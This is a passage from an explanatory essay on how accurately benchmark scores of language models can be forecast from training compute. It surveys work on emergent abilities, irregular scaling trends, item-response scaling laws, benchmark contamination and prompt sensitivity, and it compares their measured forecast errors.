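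A successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), lets several quantities vary at once, such as model size and the amount of training text, and reports more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas. Letting both vary is closer to Finnveden's problem, since he had to forecast the effect of extra text from models that had all trained on the same amount. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods give a single best curve, although extrapolations are inherently uncertain. In the invented example, a range of roughly three to six OOMs for 90% would reflect that uncertainty better than any one of the three numbers.

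### From percentage points to orders of magnitude

Owen's study of BIG-Bench and MMLU provides the best direct measurement of forecast error for published models. He tested his sigmoids on models he had left out of the fit. Epoch AI reports a mean error of 6 percentage points when predicting a benchmark's overall score at one order of magnitude more compute. The error grew gradually as the forecasts extrapolated further.

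How much compute a six-point error corresponds to depends on where the model is on the curve. On the invented benchmark, scores rise by 10 points per OOM in the middle, so six points correspond to 0.6 OOMs, or a factor of four. The sigmoid is much flatter near the top. If a forecaster predicts 90% and the model scores 84%, the model needs 1.3 OOMs more compute to reach the forecast, a factor of about 20. Forecasts of human-level performance usually concern this flatter part, because people tend to score near the maximum.

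Single tasks are harder to predict than whole benchmarks. Owen's error was below 10% for more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks, but a minority had much larger errors, and predictions were particularly poor for multiple-choice tasks. On the sigmoid, a model that scores 80% when the forecast was 90% needs 100 times more compute to reach 90%. Averaging over tasks helps because an unexpected jump on one task can offset a plateau on another. Finnveden averaged his categories hoping for the same effect, and his averages held up better than his individual curves.

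These errors are for forecasts one order of magnitude ahead, whereas the 2020 forecast covered three to six. Owen also found that the method needs models that have already made some progress on the benchmark. When a score rises steeply, a forecaster can't predict far ahead from the results of poor models alone. ANLI is an extreme case, because nearly all the GPT-3 models scored close to chance on it.

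### Why scores can jump

In 2022, Wei and others called an ability emergent if small models don't have it and larger ones suddenly do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on few-shot tests, this means models score at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Such a jump would make forecasts very difficult, because the scores of smaller models would give no sign of it.

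Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a smooth improvement in the model can look sudden when the score only counts answers that pass a threshold. Suppose a model is solving an addition problem with a five-digit answer, has the same chance of getting each digit right, and makes unrelated mistakes. If that chance rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy on each digit improves by 20 percentage points both times, but the second improvement raises the score about three times as much as the first. Giving credit for each digit would remove the apparent jump.

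Multiple-choice questions also hide progress. Suppose a question is about the capital of Australia, and the options include Canberra and Sydney. A small model might give Canberra a probability of 1% and Sydney 2%, with most of the rest on words that aren't cities. A larger model might give Canberra 20% and Sydney 30%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 4.6 to 1.6, but the model still gets no credit, because Sydney's probability rose too and is still higher than Canberra's. If an even larger model gives Canberra 45% and Sydney 25%, the score on this question jumps from 0 to 1.

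To predict when this will happen, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which can't be worked out from the loss on the right answer. Two models can give Canberra the same probability and still differ in accuracy because they give Sydney different probabilities. This may partly explain why Owen's forecasts were worst for multiple-choice tasks.

Some jumps remain even with a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks how models perform over the course of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. Besides accuracy, it uses the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. With four options, a model that gives each 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and a perfect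 model gets 0. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposes to define an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as an ability that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accepted that some jumps might be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures of a small model, including the length of the words it writes, change abruptly at the same point in training. Probably some jumps are real and others come from the scoring, depending on the task. All-or-nothing scoring is enough to explain a steep rise in arithmetic, but it can't explain why the Brier score stayed flat on MMLU.

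A smoother measure helps forecast human-level scores mainly by giving early warning. If the probability a model gives each correct digit is rising, the forecaster knows that accuracy will rise too, even while it is still near zero. But the human score is usually an accuracy, so the forecaster must eventually convert the smoother measure back into accuracy, which still has a steep part in its curve. A threshold in the loss helps even less in advance, because researchers discover it only after some model has crossed it.

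### Tasks that follow no simple trend

Sigmoids and rising straight lines also assume that more compute never lowers a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend at all. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether the score on each one was close to a straight-line function of the loss, after a simple transformation of the loss. It was for only 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

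| Kind of trend | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| inverse | the score gets worse |
| nonmonotonic | the score changes direction |
| noisy | the score improves, but very unevenly |
| trendless | the score shows no clear direction |
| breakthrough | the score stays low and then rises sharply |

On an inverse task, more compute makes performance worse, at least over the range tested. Among newer language models, for example, the match with human reading times has declined as compute increased. A nonmonotonic task is more likely to mislead a forecaster, because a decline among small models is weak evidence of how large ones will perform. In double descent, for instance, performance gets worse for a while as models grow and then improves again.

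The 39% is the share of tasks where a particularly simple law worked, and the share that can be forecast by any method may be higher. A breakthrough task can follow a sigmoid, so it counts as irregular here even though Finnveden's or Owen's method might fit it reasonably well. Lourie and colleagues also relied on data from two earlier projects, which may have shared problems.

Their other finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns the loss itself. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on one common text. The choice of that text can change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different web collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve of score against loss when the common text was web pages. When it was computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On the reading test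 CoQA, changing the common text reversed which collection looked better.

Finnveden's main assumption was that two GPT-like models with equal loss will do about equally well on tasks. Lourie and colleagues find that this often holds, but that "equal loss" has no single meaning when the models are trained on different text. Finnveden estimated PaLM's loss from its size and amount of training text, as if Google had used the same kind of text as OpenAI. Nobody knows how much this changed PaLM's position on his curve.

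### Why newer studies look more accurate

Five months later, a group at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. Instead of going through the loss, they fitted accuracy directly to compute:

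−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants for each benchmark. The curve is S-shaped like a sigmoid but approaches its maximum more slowly. On the invented benchmark, it reaches 90% after 5.4 OOMs and 95% after 7.9. These figures fall between those for the sigmoid and those for the curve with a fixed share of errors. It also assumes a ceiling of 100%, although the paper includes a version with a lower ceiling.

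Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken law with one break. Each formula was better on six of the 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Error of the direct law, in points | Error of the broken law, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
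| WebQuestions | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |

So the good result depends more on the conditions than on having found the one right formula. One team trained all the models with the same design, the same mix of text and 20 tokens per parameter, so compute was almost the only thing that changed. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and the predictions reached only 0.8 orders of magnitude ahead.

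The fit also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores vary too much. That is sensible when fitting a curve, but it means the law can't show when scores on a task will start to improve. In round 3 of ANLI, only the largest of the eight GPT-3 models would have met this condition, and one point isn't enough to fit a curve.

The findings of Lourie and colleagues and the Apple group are therefore compatible. Lourie's tasks include many that small models can barely do, while the Apple benchmarks are mostly ones that developers use because they respond well to scale. A forecaster who controls the training and picks a benchmark that responds well to scale can expect an error of a few points when extrapolating a short distance. Finnveden had neither of these advantages when forecasting PaLM and GPT-4.

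Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy will develop, rather than choosing a formula. The group includes all three researchers who wrote the 2025 study of irregular trends. They used public records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network receives the model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Averaging those probabilities into one loss would hide whether the model has improved on common words, rare names or something else.

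On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The network also produces a range for each forecast. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

But the task was much easier than forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet. The network received the first 20% of each training run and predicted the remaining 80%, which is at most a factor of five in compute. A developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run that has already used a fifth of its compute budget, but can't use it to estimate how many OOMs separate today's best model from human level.

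Errors can also be low because the scores barely change. On MMLU, always guessing the average accuracy from the earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points, so an error of 4 points on this test, though small, shows almost no ability to forecast. The sigmoid had an error of 3.6 points, a broken law 4.0, and the network 2.0.

For the question of human level, the most important result is that the errors of the sigmoids and broken laws were about four times as large on unfamiliar models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues tested the methods on two model families that differed from the familiar models in size, training text and, in one case, basic design. Forecasts made in 2020 were also about unfamiliar models, built by other companies with other methods.

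In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) address this by giving each model family its own level of efficiency, in addition to an effect of model size and training text that all families share. They conclude from hundreds of open models that a single curve for all families is inadequate. Their method can produce a range for an untested model's score. For a completely new family, though, the range has to be wide enough to allow for the family's unknown efficiency.

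### Looking at single questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from school and aptitude testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, z. The chance of a right answer is

σ(d × (θ − z))

where σ is the sigmoid function and d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. In data from 6,612 saved versions of language models, ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. So a forecaster can extend a straight line for ability and calculate the benchmark score from the difficulties of its questions.

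This helps explain why benchmark curves come in so many shapes. Suppose half the questions on a test become solvable at around 10²² FLOP and the other half at around 10²⁷, and the chance of answering each question correctly rises from 12% to 88% over two orders of magnitude of compute. The total score rises to about 50%, gains less than 2 points between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and then gains 38 points between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. Anyone who saw only the models up to 10²⁵ would conclude that the score was levelling off for good, even though the models' ability rose steadily throughout.

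The method also greatly reduces the number of questions needed to test a new model. Once Truong and colleagues had estimated the questions' difficulties from existing models, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark, out of 37,682 questions in total, to estimate a new model's ability. They also used the probability a model gave to the right option instead of marking its answer right or wrong, which gives some information even about questions the model fails. Still, there is little basis for estimating a question's difficulty if it is so hard that every existing model is guessing. The approach is therefore least certain about the hardest questions, which determine how much compute the last few points need.

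The table compares the conditions behind the measured errors.

| Forecast | What the forecaster knew | Distance ahead | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall scores | published models of 11 designs | 1 OOM | 6 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct law | smaller runs with the same training recipe | up to 0.8 OOMs | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues, sigmoids | the true future loss | up to 0.7 OOMs | 3.6 points |
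| Hu and colleagues, neural network | the first 20% of the same run | up to 0.7 OOMs | 2.0 points |

Only Epoch AI's test reaches a third of the way to the low end of Finnveden's range, and it barely does. The newer methods have made short forecasts more accurate, but they have not shown that anyone can forecast several OOMs ahead.

### Leaked questions and changed prompts

A curve can fit the scores perfectly and still mislead if the scores are wrong. The clearest case is contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training text. If 10% of the questions have leaked and the model has memorized all their answers, a true score of 60% becomes 64%.

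Such an error would matter little if it raised every score equally, but larger models usually memorise more. Suppose that on the invented benchmark the smallest model has memorised none of the leaked questions, the middle one half and the largest all of them. The scores become 40%, 52.5% and 64%. A straight line fitted to these reaches 90% after 2.2 OOMs instead of 3.0, but a model with that much compute would score only about 82% on questions that had not leaked. The contaminated scores fit a straight line almost as well as the clean ones, so the contamination can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

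Contamination also tends to grow with time, because people discuss popular benchmarks online and later training text includes those discussions. A trend across several years can therefore reflect leaked answers as well as real progress. Private questions, or questions written after the training text was collected, protect against contamination better than any statistical correction, but a developer can still train on very similar questions.

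The wording and layout of the prompt can matter even more. Adding worked examples alone raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions by 27 points. Matching that gain through scale would take almost four OOMs more compute, at the rate scores rose between the two largest GPT-3 models. Someone who compared an old score without examples to a new score with them would therefore attribute a large gain to scale when scale might have contributed nothing.

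Keeping the prompt fixed avoids this mistake, but the trend still depends on the prompt. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format helped the full GPT-3 but hurt the smallest version, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. Lourie and colleagues found a similar problem with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Scores changed direction as the loss fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options, so the cause is uncertain. A forecast from either study would have applied to that study's version of the test, so a human score collected with a different set of options would have been the wrong target.
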